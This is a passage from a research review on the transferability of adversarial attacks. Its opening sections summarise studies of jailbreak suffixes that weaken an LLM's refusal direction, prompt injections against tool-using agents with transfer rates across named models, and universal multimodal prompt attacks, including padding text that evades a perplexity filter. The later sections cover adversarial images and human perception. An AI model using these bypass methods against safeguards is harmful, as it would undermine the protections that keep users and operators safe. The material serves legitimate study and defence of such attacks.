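In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for measurable properties that might explain these differences. For each of four small open models, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

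Their main measure relies on the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Earlier work had found that subtracting this direction makes refusals less common. The "suffix push" is how far a suffix moves the model's activity back along this direction. For example, if the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix changes the activity from (5, 2) to (1, 3), the push is 4. The team separately measured the sideways shift, which is 1 in this example.

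A larger push was associated with more success on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. The same increase in the similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one multiplied the odds by only 1.1 to 1.9, and similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in success. A suffix therefore seems to work across requests by weakening a general tendency to refuse, largely regardless of their subject.

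The push may be a sign that the model is about to comply, however, rather than an independent cause. The team measured it with the suffix already in place, and a model about to comply would be expected to show less activity along the refusal direction. A direct test gave modest support for a causal role. When the search for suffixes on Llama 3.2 also favoured a larger push, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but stronger settings lowered it.

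Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on a defence, similarly reports that suffixes that fitted their original request poorly succeeded on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for those that fitted it well. Fitting a suffix too closely to one request apparently makes it less universal, just as fitting an image attack too closely to one network makes it transfer less well to others.

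Ball and colleagues have less evidence about transfer between models. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than the other way round. The push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to find any pattern. Each model has its own refusal direction, so a suffix can act on several models only because they all take text as input.

### Measurements on commercial models

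A related attack, prompt injection, targets agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working for someone else. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) measured the two kinds of reuse separately in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the unwanted action.

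Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, injections that another language model wrote for many tasks at once succeeded about as often as injections written for a single task (45.2% versus 44.6%). The multi-task injections also worked nearly as well on travel bookings, which were left out of the search. Against GPT-5, the same method succeeded 4.7% of the time overall and 0% on travel bookings, even though the attacker could query GPT-5 during the search.

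To measure transfer, the team took injections found by gradient search on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model under attack | Injection made for one task | Injection made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
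| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

If anything, these rates overstate how often injections transfer, because the team tested only injections that had worked at least once on the source model. Even so, the injections mostly failed to transfer outside the Qwen family. The commercial models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

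Injections made to work on many tasks also appear to transfer better to other models. They were weaker on the source model than injections made for one task, but stronger on the other Qwen models. On Qwen3-32B they kept about three quarters of their original success rate, compared with 40% for single-task injections. An injection that has to work in many situations may depend less on the peculiarities of one model, much as averaging over several source networks helps image attacks. The comparison covers only 20 combinations of tasks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

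### One prompt with many images

With multimodal models, an attack can also reuse the same words with different pictures. *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which someone tampers with the ending of a useful-looking prompt and shares it online. Other people paste it in with their own pictures, and the model gives the reply the attacker chose, whatever the pictures show.

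An ending found with one picture tends to fail on the next. Zeng and colleagues therefore alternated between two steps, making the training pictures harder for the current ending and then improving the ending on those pictures:

choose v to minimise the average over images of ( the highest J that a change to the image can cause )

Here J is low when the model gives the attacker's reply. The attack uses the altered pictures only for training and does not change the user's own picture. DM-UAP uses a similar idea for universal image perturbations. In *GhostPrompt*, training on altered pictures helped more than adding data did. A simpler method trained on 1,000 ordinary pictures soon levelled off at a lower success rate.

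The team tested four open models from 2023 with several target replies. The most informative target is "too late", since a model would rarely give that answer to a question about a picture on its own. Success rates on new pictures were 58% to 59% for MiniGPT-4, 55% to 56% for BLIP-2, 47% to 51% for InstructBLIP and 34% to 35% for LLaVA-1.5. For "yes", the rate on LLaVA-1.5 was 36% on one set of pictures, barely above the best rival method's 33%. One prompt can work on a large share of pictures, but these rates are well below the 90% or more that universal image perturbations reach on some classifiers.

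The endings are visible and read oddly. Their perplexity was about 865, compared with more than 3,000 for several rival methods, and a filter that rejects high-perplexity text cut the success rate on MiniGPT-4 to 12.7%. But perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so enough ordinary text can hide a short strange passage. When the team added such text, perplexity dropped to 49 and the success rate rose back to 45.9%. Training MiniGPT-4 on examples of the attack lowered the success rate from about 60% to 20%, but also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary questions from about 92% to 65%.

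Zeng and colleagues also tested transfer by using MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 together to make a prompt, then trying it on other models. The prompt did better than the other gradient-based attacks, and better than two query-based attacks in two of three comparisons. They did not test any current commercial models, on which the injections of Hofer and colleagues mostly failed.

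## Whether images made to fool networks also sway people

Anyone who wants to sway people with altered images has to rely on transfer from networks, since nobody can measure the gradients of a brain. Querying is hardly more practical, because a person would have to judge hundreds of versions of one picture and might not give the same answer to the same version twice.

Elsayed and colleagues therefore treated human vision as another model that the attack had not been built on. They made images that fooled a group of networks and showed them to people. There were already hints that such attacks might affect people. Perturbations made to work on many models or from many angles sometimes contain features that people recognise, such as the toaster-like shapes in a sticker that makes networks classify an image as a toaster.

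### Brief views and an imitation retina

The 2018 experiment used three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, the team computed a perturbation that pushed ten convolutional networks towards the other class in the pair. They combined the networks' probabilities for a class y with a geometric mean:

P(y) ∝ ( P₁(y) · P₂(y) · … · P₁₀(y) )^(1/10)

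The geometric mean of the networks' probabilities stays low if any one network gives the target class a very low probability, so the attack has to raise that network's probability too. If one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.45, but the geometric mean is 0.03. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of up to ξ = 32 brightness steps, which viewers could see, and for the main task they kept only the images that fooled all ten networks.

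They also put a layer that imitates the retina in front of the networks. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, whereas a network receives every part of a picture equally sharply. The layer blurs the picture more with distance from its centre, by an amount based on measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. The attack computes its gradients through this layer, so it gains nothing from detail that a viewer could not see.

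Thirty-eight people took part. On each trial, a picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that cut short further processing, and the participant pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The brief view allows a small influence to show. It also limits feedback from later to earlier stages of the visual system, and the ten networks have no such feedback.

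Any noise might cause more errors, so the team also showed pictures with the perturbation turned upside down as a control. On two networks outside the group of ten, the original perturbations produced the intended label 57% to 89% of the time, and the flipped ones did so at most 1.5% of the time. In another condition, neither available answer was correct, as when participants saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". Noise that only made the aeroplane harder to recognise would give them no reason to prefer "dog".

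When neither answer was correct, people chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs, and most often for spiders and snakes. When one answer was correct, they made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. This difference was clear for the pets and the vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes.

Veerabadran and colleagues, a team that includes most of the 2018 authors, present these results again as Experiment 1 of their 2023 paper. The two papers report the same number of participants for each pair of classes, and the later paper's data statement credits the earlier publication, so they count as one experiment. The later paper gives a clearer estimate of the effect, with an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) for the original perturbations than for the flipped ones. The true uncertainty may be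 somewhat larger, because the analysis seems to treat 91 averages from 38 people as if each came from a different person.

With changes as large as 32 steps, a perturbation might cover up the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped version would cover up something else. To check this, Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to classify the cats and dogs. The error rate was 13.5% with the original perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. Elsayed and colleagues had assumed that viewers with unlimited time would still give the original label. The follow-up results suggest that this was not true of every picture, and that covered-up detail may account for part of the 2018 effect.

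### Pairs of pictures and unlimited time

In Experiments 2 to 4, participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a member of a named class. Both versions showed the same thing, so participants could not choose by what was pictured. The team used six networks to make smaller perturbations, limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. People took part online, on different screens and at different distances, so the perturbations also had to work after random rotation, resizing and shifting.

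The table uses "cat" as the example class. The last column combines all four sizes and gives 95% confidence intervals for how far above 50% people chose the version the networks favoured.

| Experiment | One version | The other version | People | Percentage points above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat, altered to be more cat-like to the networks | The same cat, altered to be less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 |
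| 3 | Another object, altered towards "cat" | The same object, with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 |
| 4 | Another object, altered towards "cat" | The same object, altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 |

The question in Experiment 2 is natural because one picture of a cat can look more cat-like than another. But a perturbation could make a picture look more cat-like just by sharpening it, and its counterpart could make it look less cat-like by blurring it. Experiment 3 controls for this by using the same noise in both versions. Mirroring the noise left to right is a stricter control than turning it upside down, because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do.

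Equal amounts of noise can differ in how visible they are once added to a picture, so people in Experiment 3 might have picked whichever version looked more distorted. In a separate test, the targeted versions did look more distorted, but this did not explain people's choices.

Experiment 4 gives the strongest evidence. Participants chose the more cat-like of two versions of an image in some blocks of trials, and the more truck-like version in others. Someone who always prefers the sharper, brighter or more distorted version will pick the same one for both questions and score 50% on average. A higher average is possible only if the answer depends on the question. The drawback is that the question makes little sense when both pictures show, for example, an omelette. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that participants typically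 felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

The effect grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was already reliable at 2 brightness steps in all three experiments. The figures given earlier for people (52%) and an unseen network (85.3%) come from Experiment 4 at this size. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were coin tosses, it would have determined about 4 in every 100 choices for people and 71 in every 100 for the network.

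Such a small shift shows up only in a large sample. Each participant judged 96 pairs, or 24 at each size if the sizes were equally common. Someone who guesses on 24 pairs will typically score about 10 points above or below 50%, so a 2-point shift is almost impossible to detect in one person's score. The average score of 389 people is typically off by only about half a point, but it doesn't show how the shift is spread among them.

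When people had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps, so they were not fooled in the way a network is. The networks also did not predict very well which pictures would sway people most. Veerabadran and colleagues compared the strength of people's preference in each pair of pictures with that of the unseen network. The rank correlations in the three experiments were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18, where 1 would mean that people and the network ranked the pairs in the same order.

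These experiments make two ideas from 2018 look less convincing. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the retinal layer was important, because a perturbed cat looked less like a dog to them when they left the layer out. The 2023 team found no reliably strong benefit from including it. The earlier paper also suggested that feedback connections in the brain might protect people who have time to look carefully, but participants in the later experiments had unlimited time and still showed a bias. Feedback may still reduce the effect, but the two tasks are too different to tell by comparing their results.

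Veerabadran and colleagues list other possible reasons why people are so much harder to sway than networks. Some participants will have stopped paying attention on some trials, which pulls the average towards 50%, although the team excluded anyone who gave wrong answers on occasional pairs where the answer was obvious. People also learn from far richer experience than a collection of photographs, use their vision for much more than naming objects, and perceive scenes in three dimensions. Other research has linked each of these differences to greater robustness in networks, but the experiments on people tested none of them. Images made using networks trained to resist small perturbations have since had larger effects on people.

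Both papers raise the possibility that altering a politician's photograph could make the politician seem more or less trustworthy. The experiments covered only animals, vegetables and everyday objects, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for impressions such as trust.

### Convolutional and self-attention networks

If people and networks respond to the same perturbations, the reason might be that convolutional networks are built somewhat like the visual system. Both analyse small regions first and combine the results in stages. Vision transformers use self-attention, which can relate distant parts of a picture from the start. Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations with each type of network, using the same training data for both. The two types had similar accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%).

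In a version of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture 51.5% of the time with the convolutional perturbations and 52.5% of the time with the self-attention ones. Both rates were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). A network evidently doesn't need to resemble the visual system in structure for its perturbations to sway people.

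Experiment 5 compared the two types of network directly. Its 396 participants saw two versions of a photograph, one altered by each type of network towards the same class, with changes of up to 16 steps. They chose the version that looked more like that class, and preferred the self-attention version about 60% to 63% of the time. The team attributes this to self-attention networks relying more on shape, as people do. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects, and people tended to prefer the version whose perturbation had stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

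This preference is much larger than the 1-point gap in the other comparison, perhaps partly because of the design. Both versions in Experiment 5 targeted the same class, so the team could not reverse the question as they did in Experiment 4. A participant who picks the version with more visible structure, whatever the question, would also favour self-attention. The team found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets of pictures, but participants could still have a general preference for stronger edges.

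Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that adversarial perturbations contain real information about classes, and adds that people are sensitive to some of that information. The comparison of architectures supports the conclusion only indirectly, because it kept the training images the same. Training the same architecture on different images would test the conclusion better.

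### Can people guess what the machine will answer?

A similar dispute concerns fooling images, patterns made from scratch that look like nothing in particular but that a network labels with great confidence. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. In the first of eight experiments, about 200 participants saw 48 patterns made to fool AlexNet. For each pattern, they chose between AlexNet's label and a label from another of the patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants picked it more often than chance.

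Later experiments gave participants more options or used other kinds of image, and large majorities still agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance. In one version, participants answered the question "What is this?" with no mention of a machine, and the result was almost the same.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed these data. They objected to counting how many people beat chance. With 48 labels, someone guessing at random will match the machine on one picture out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that rule, 45% of people guessing at random would agree with the machine. The average share of pictures on which people and the machine agreed is much less impressive, as the table shows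 (all figures are percentages).

| Images and options | People counted as agreeing | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Images like television static, 8 options | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
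| Altered handwritten digits, 9 options | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a patch of noise, 2 options | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
| Objects with an altered surface, 2 options | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

Of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels, none agreed with the machine on even half of the pictures. But the two columns measure different things, and both matter for a population-level effect. A weak tendency that nearly everyone shares will produce a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second.

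The agreement also came from a minority of the patterns. One that AlexNet labeled a chain-link fence did look like one. On 21 of the 48 patterns, people agreed with AlexNet's label no more often than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple visible features to rule out labels. For example, one pattern that AlexNet labels a volcano contains a bright orange curve, so "volcano" is a sensible guess if the other options are random objects. The team repeated the task with ten of the patterns and 200 people. Half chose between the machine's label and three random ones, and they agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The other half chose from labels that all shared a visible feature with the pattern, such as "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano" for the orange curve. They agreed with the machine 28.5% of the time.

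The drop is partly due to the researchers picking the competing labels by eye for how well they suited the patterns. But AlexNet also had those labels among its thousand options and was still more than 99% confident in its own. The patterns evidently contained something that led AlexNet to a single label but left people with several reasonable guesses.

How often people agreed with the network also depended on which pattern represented a class. The network was equally confident about different patterns for the same label, but people agreed with it well above chance on the most convincing patterns and below chance on the least convincing. When the team used static-like images made to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, agreement was at chance, and no single image raised it significantly above that level.

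The last experiment bears most directly on transfer because it used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way. If transfer between networks predicted transfer to people, people should have tended to choose the same labels. They again agreed with the networks far more often than chance when the alternatives were random labels, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels. Nearly all networks can therefore agree on an image's label without people favoring that label over its competitors.

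More recent networks have not closed the gap. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used 1,008 controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two networks give confident but different answers. The researchers made them with an image generator instead of altering photographs. When they took into account how strongly each network preferred its answer and how confident people were, they found a weak positive relationship for the two convolutional networks.

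The 2023 experiments address much of this criticism. Their results are average choices, so many people scoring slightly above chance would not look like strong agreement. In Experiment 4, both options were targets of an attack, and reversing the question removed any advantage one picture had over the other. Participants could have worked out an answer from an orange curve, but hardly from a change of 2 brightness steps.

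The experiments don't answer one part of the objection, because all four pairs of classes in Experiment 4 matched an animal with a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. People could score above 50% by responding to something as general as curved rather than straight edges, or a hint of fur. The perturbations would still be influencing their choices, but through the kind of feature Dujmović and colleagues describe, which many classes share, rather than through anything specific to cats. The 2018 experiment used similar classes, such as cats and dogs, but with much larger perturbations and very brief views. Nobody seems to have tested similar classes with tiny perturbations and unlimited time.

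Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could find the gibbon in the altered panda, even when forced to choose. They attributed this to the limits of the eye and the screen, since many such perturbations are too small to change any displayed pixel. The perturbations in the 2023 experiments were small but large enough to change the displayed image, so the results do not contradict that doubt.

### What brain scans add

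Since participants felt that their choices were arbitrary, it would help to know whether the perturbations affect brain activity. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. These participants saw 48 pictures of faces and objects in four versions: unaltered, altered by each of two attacks designed to make the network VGG-19 classify them as "gibbon", and covered in random noise.

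The team compared the brain with the network by measuring how differently each responded to every pair of pictures. The pattern of differences in parts of the visual cortex resembled the network's when people viewed the adversarial versions, but not when they viewed the random noise. Participants' behaviour did not change. They had to press a button whenever a picture belonged to the same category (living or non-living) as the one before, and their accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.2% in all four conditions. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual areas register adversarial noise and that a later stage corrects for it.

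The evidence for such a correction is weak. Telling faces from objects is so easy that the task could not have revealed a shift of a few percentage points. The imaging result is hard to interpret because brain responses to the unaltered pictures did not significantly resemble the network's either. The researchers also matched the strength of the random noise to that of the attacks by eye, so the two may have differed in ways unrelated to fooling a network.

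Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared perturbed photographs with fooling images that look like noise. They scanned the brains of three people, one of them an author, who viewed 40 photographs, a perturbed copy of each, and 40 noise images that AlexNet gave the same labels as the photographs. In all five visual areas the team examined, responses to the original photographs were much more similar to responses to the perturbed copies than to responses to the noise images, which matched what people saw in the pictures. AlexNet's final answers grouped the photographs with the noise images instead of the perturbed copies.

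This result fits the finding that fooling images mean little to people, but it is weaker evidence about subtle influence. A perturbed photograph is almost identical to the original, so brain responses to the two should be similar. The bias in people's choices would correspond to a small shift in brain responses towards the attack's target class, and Zhang and colleagues did not look for one.

Veerabadran and colleagues summarise more direct evidence from another team, which trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted. But the alterations were easy to see, and a person could have guessed the intended answer. The question is still open for changes too small to notice. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) describes attacks on networks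 that predict activity in human brain areas for faces, bodies and scenes. Most of its analyses use changes that people could not detect in a pilot test, but the effect of such targeted noise on real brain responses is unknown, according to the paper.

### No test of one fixed perturbation on people

Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues made a separate perturbation for each photograph in their experiments. No published experiment seems to have tested whether one perturbation can push people towards the same answer on many photographs.

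Papers on universal perturbations, including the one by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, base their claims about people on sample pictures. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) concludes from two altered photographs, in which a crane and some cups remain recognisable, that its perturbations do not affect human classification. Judging by recognisability alone would have missed the effect that the images in Experiments 2 to 4 had on people.

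The flipped and mirrored controls give some reason to doubt that a fixed perturbation would work well. They contained the same noise as the originals, but misaligned with the photograph, and people were less inclined to choose the targeted class. So at least part of the effect depends on how a perturbation fits its picture. Elsayed and colleagues noticed informally that their perturbations broke up or strengthened the edges of objects and made use of dark areas, where small changes are easier to see. A fixed pattern cannot follow the outlines of objects that differ from one photograph to the next. However, these perturbations were not designed to work on more than one picture, so the controls do not show that a perturbation designed for many pictures would fail.

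Universal perturbations could still sway people more than per-instance ones do, because they contain recognisable fragments, such as a bird's head. Park and colleagues found that these fragments become clearer as a perturbation has to work on more images. But the universal perturbations transferred much less well than per-instance ones to VGG-16, and even to a second copy of the ResNet-18 they came from. This suggests they would also work less well on people if people respond like another unseen network, though the weak transfer may not matter if people are swayed by recognisable content.

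The nearest thing to a test is a prediction from a model of the visual system. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) looks for image changes that steer neural activity in a chosen direction, and asks whether one change could serve for all images, as tinted glasses do. The researchers optimised perturbations v₁ to v_K for K images at once and added a penalty for differences between them:

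penalty = (average distance of each vₖ from their mean) / (size of their mean)

The penalty is zero when all the perturbations are identical, and giving it more weight makes them more similar. The model predicted that precise control requires perturbations fitted to each image. Biasing a choice between two pictures is much easier, so a fixed pattern too crude for precise control might still shift people's choices by a point or two.

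Testing universal perturbations on people would require a different control from the mirrored perturbations used in 2018. Mirroring works for a per-instance perturbation because it breaks the match with the picture, but a universal perturbation isn't matched to any one picture. Shapes in it, such as a bird's head, also stay recognizable when mirrored. The design of Experiment 4 would be easier to adapt. Researchers could add one fixed pattern aimed at "cat" and another aimed at "truck" to the same set of photographs, then ask some viewers which version looks more like a cat and others which looks more like a truck.

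## Stronger effects on people, found with robust networks

Perturbations made with ordinary networks shift people's choices by a few percentage points. Those made with robust networks can change most of people's answers. A robust network gets its resistance from adversarial training. At each step, the developer looks for the perturbation within a size bound that raises the network's loss the most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image:

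choose the parameters to minimise the average over images of ( the highest J(x + v, y) that any v within the bound can cause )

This training uses no information about human vision, yet the perturbations that fool the resulting networks often show parts of recognisable objects.

### Why these perturbations look like objects

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain the difference with an invented classification task. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 0.03 from zero on the label's side. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it falls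 on the correct side of zero about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on that average because it is right more often than the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, which cuts the classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. The same attack cannot change the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their task, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

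The attack on the weak features makes thousands of tiny changes, which would look like noise in a photograph. To fool the robust classifier, an attacker has to change the strong feature, which in a photograph might be the outline of an ear or a beak. The team's experiments fit this account. The gradients of robust networks followed edges and other visible features, and large perturbations made with these networks often turned a picture into something people could take for another class. Large perturbations made with ordinary networks looked like noise on the original picture.

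The invented task also suggests why attacks that transfer between ordinary networks hardly affect people. The networks all use the weak features, but a person who relies on the strong feature will not notice the change.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomized smoothing produces the same recognisable patterns as adversarial training. Randomized smoothing makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, also showed the reverse, that training networks to have gradients that match human perception makes them more robust.

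In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju give a more general explanation. Natural-looking images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, so the gradient at any photograph splits into a natural component, which keeps the image natural-looking, and an unnatural component, which does not. They prove that, for very small random changes, the unnatural component's share of the gradient's squared length equals the share of the network's response that comes from unnatural changes. If the natural component has length 4 and the unnatural component length 3, that share is 9/25, or 36%. If robust training shrinks the unnatural component to length 1, the share drops to 1/17, or about 6%, and the gradient points almost entirely towards other natural-looking images.

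Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the natural part survives because the network still has to classify real photographs, which requires responding to the features that distinguish the classes. They also find that excessive robustness reduces both accuracy and the match with human perception.

### Nine categories and a fifth of a second

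Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested how strongly such perturbations affect people. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 network and three versions trained against perturbations with ℓ2 norms of up to 1, 3 and 10 respectively, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. With each version, they altered photographs to move the network either away from the correct category or towards a chosen one.

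The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and no mask of random patterns followed. They then chose among nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The team used easy trials with circles and triangles to estimate how often each person pressed a button at random, and corrected the results for this.

Most of the results are for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 30. The pictures had 150,528 pixel values, so this is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 brightness steps out of 255, or a tenth of the values by about 62 steps. Random noise begins to affect people's accuracy at about this size, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. The ℓ2 distance between two natural photographs is typically about 130.

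With the network trained at size 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When the perturbation aimed at a chosen category, people named that category 60% of the time. Guessing among nine buttons would give about 11%, and people rarely guess when they clearly see an unaltered animal. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in a real photograph of the target category also had almost no effect, since a change of size 30 covers less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs.

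The size of the changes therefore does not fully explain the larger effect. Changing every value in one of these pictures by 16 steps, the most that Veerabadran and colleagues allowed in their later experiments, gives an ℓ2 norm of 24. Their participants still made few errors when naming what a single altered picture showed.

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second copy of the robust network, trained from a different random starting point. People needed perturbations about twice as large as this copy did to be misled equally often. In the earlier linear example of transfer between two classifiers, a factor of two corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between their weight vectors.

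The network trained against perturbations of size 3 was the most effective at steering people. The one trained at size 10 was slightly less effective, and the one trained at size 1 was much less effective. This fits the view of Srinivas and colleagues that a network can be too robust as well as not robust enough. Networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations also had significantly weaker effects on people than those trained against ℓ2 perturbations.

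The effect also appeared with other starting images. People chose the target 51% of the time when the starting pictures came from a different source, and 55% of the time for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. They chose it 70% of the time when the starting image was pure noise, although for some categories the resulting images were often unconvincing. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The team could also steer people towards a mixture of two categories, such as frog and bird, which split their answers between the two.

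These are averages over many people and pictures, and some pictures had answers from only two people. A rate of 60% could mean that most people chose the target on every picture, or that everyone chose it on some pictures and nobody did on others. The 90% figure is more informative because anyone immune to the perturbations would have kept naming the original category, so at most about a tenth of participants can have been immune.

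### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argued that people have no true adversarial examples. They show a photograph of bananas that an ordinary ResNet-50 labels an African crocodile after each pixel value is changed by at most 1% of the brightness range. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change this small can make people see an arbitrary picture as an arbitrary other object. People rely heavily on shape, which tiny changes cannot alter very much.

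Wichmann and Geirhos exclude pictures that are hard to recognise, ambiguous pictures such as the duck-rabbit, and visual illusions. These depend on special pictures, whereas an attacker can find an adversarial perturbation of a network for almost any picture. They also discount the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues because it showed pictures very briefly and used pairs of similar classes, and because people made many errors even without an attack.

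They say they would change their minds given evidence from a forced choice between "banana" and "crocodile", with the picture at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. The table compares this test with two of the experiments on people. The ℓ2 limits are for a picture with 150,528 values.

| | Test of the conjecture | Gaziv and colleagues | Veerabadran and colleagues, Experiment 4, smallest changes |
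|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Two labels | Nine labels | Two versions of one picture |
| Viewing time | At least 100 to 200 ms | 200 ms | Unlimited |
| Largest change to one value | 2.55 steps | No separate limit | 2 steps |
| Largest possible ℓ2 norm | 3.9 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Result | People would have to answer "crocodile" | 60% chose the target | 52% chose the favoured version |

Neither experiment refutes the conjecture. Veerabadran and colleagues kept their perturbations within the size limit, but these produced only a slight bias, and nobody mistook one object for another. Gaziv and colleagues changed what people reported seeing, with adequate viewing time and a wide range of starting pictures, but their perturbations were nearly eight times the limit. Even with their most effective network, people chose the target more than 10% of the time only once the perturbation's norm reached about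 9.

Whether the larger perturbations count as adversarial depends partly on the definition. One objection is that they add visible features of the target. If a picture of a dog has gained a cat's face, a person who answers "cat" may be describing it correctly. Tsipras and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 norm of 40 on the same nine categories and acknowledged that changes this large can truly change an image's class. Gaziv and colleagues state on their demonstration page that studies of adversarial attacks typically use norms of 3 or less.

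Elsayed and colleagues judge a picture by the label people would give it with unlimited time. Gaziv and colleagues found that lengthening the view to as much as 800 milliseconds hardly weakened the effect, so people might well give the new label however long they looked. If so, many of the altered pictures would also count as pictures of the target category under Elsayed and colleagues' rule.

There is also a good case for calling them adversarial. The usual definition for networks limits the size of the change and takes the correct label from the original picture, but it does not require the change to be meaningless. The perturbations were also small by two relevant standards, since random noise of the same size barely affects people and two photographs typically differ by more than four times as much. Before the experiment, many researchers would have expected people's answers to be stable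 under any change of this size. Unlike illusions or ambiguous figures, the perturbations worked on ordinary photographs not chosen for being easy to confuse.

The objection seems stronger if "adversarial" implies deception. Someone who sees a cat because the picture now contains cat-like features has not been deceived in the way a network has when it classifies an unchanged bunch of bananas as a crocodile. But the experiment does show a large population-level effect. Without any feedback from viewers, a computer can work out a fairly small change to a picture that leads most of them to the same chosen answer.

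### Helping people to recognise things

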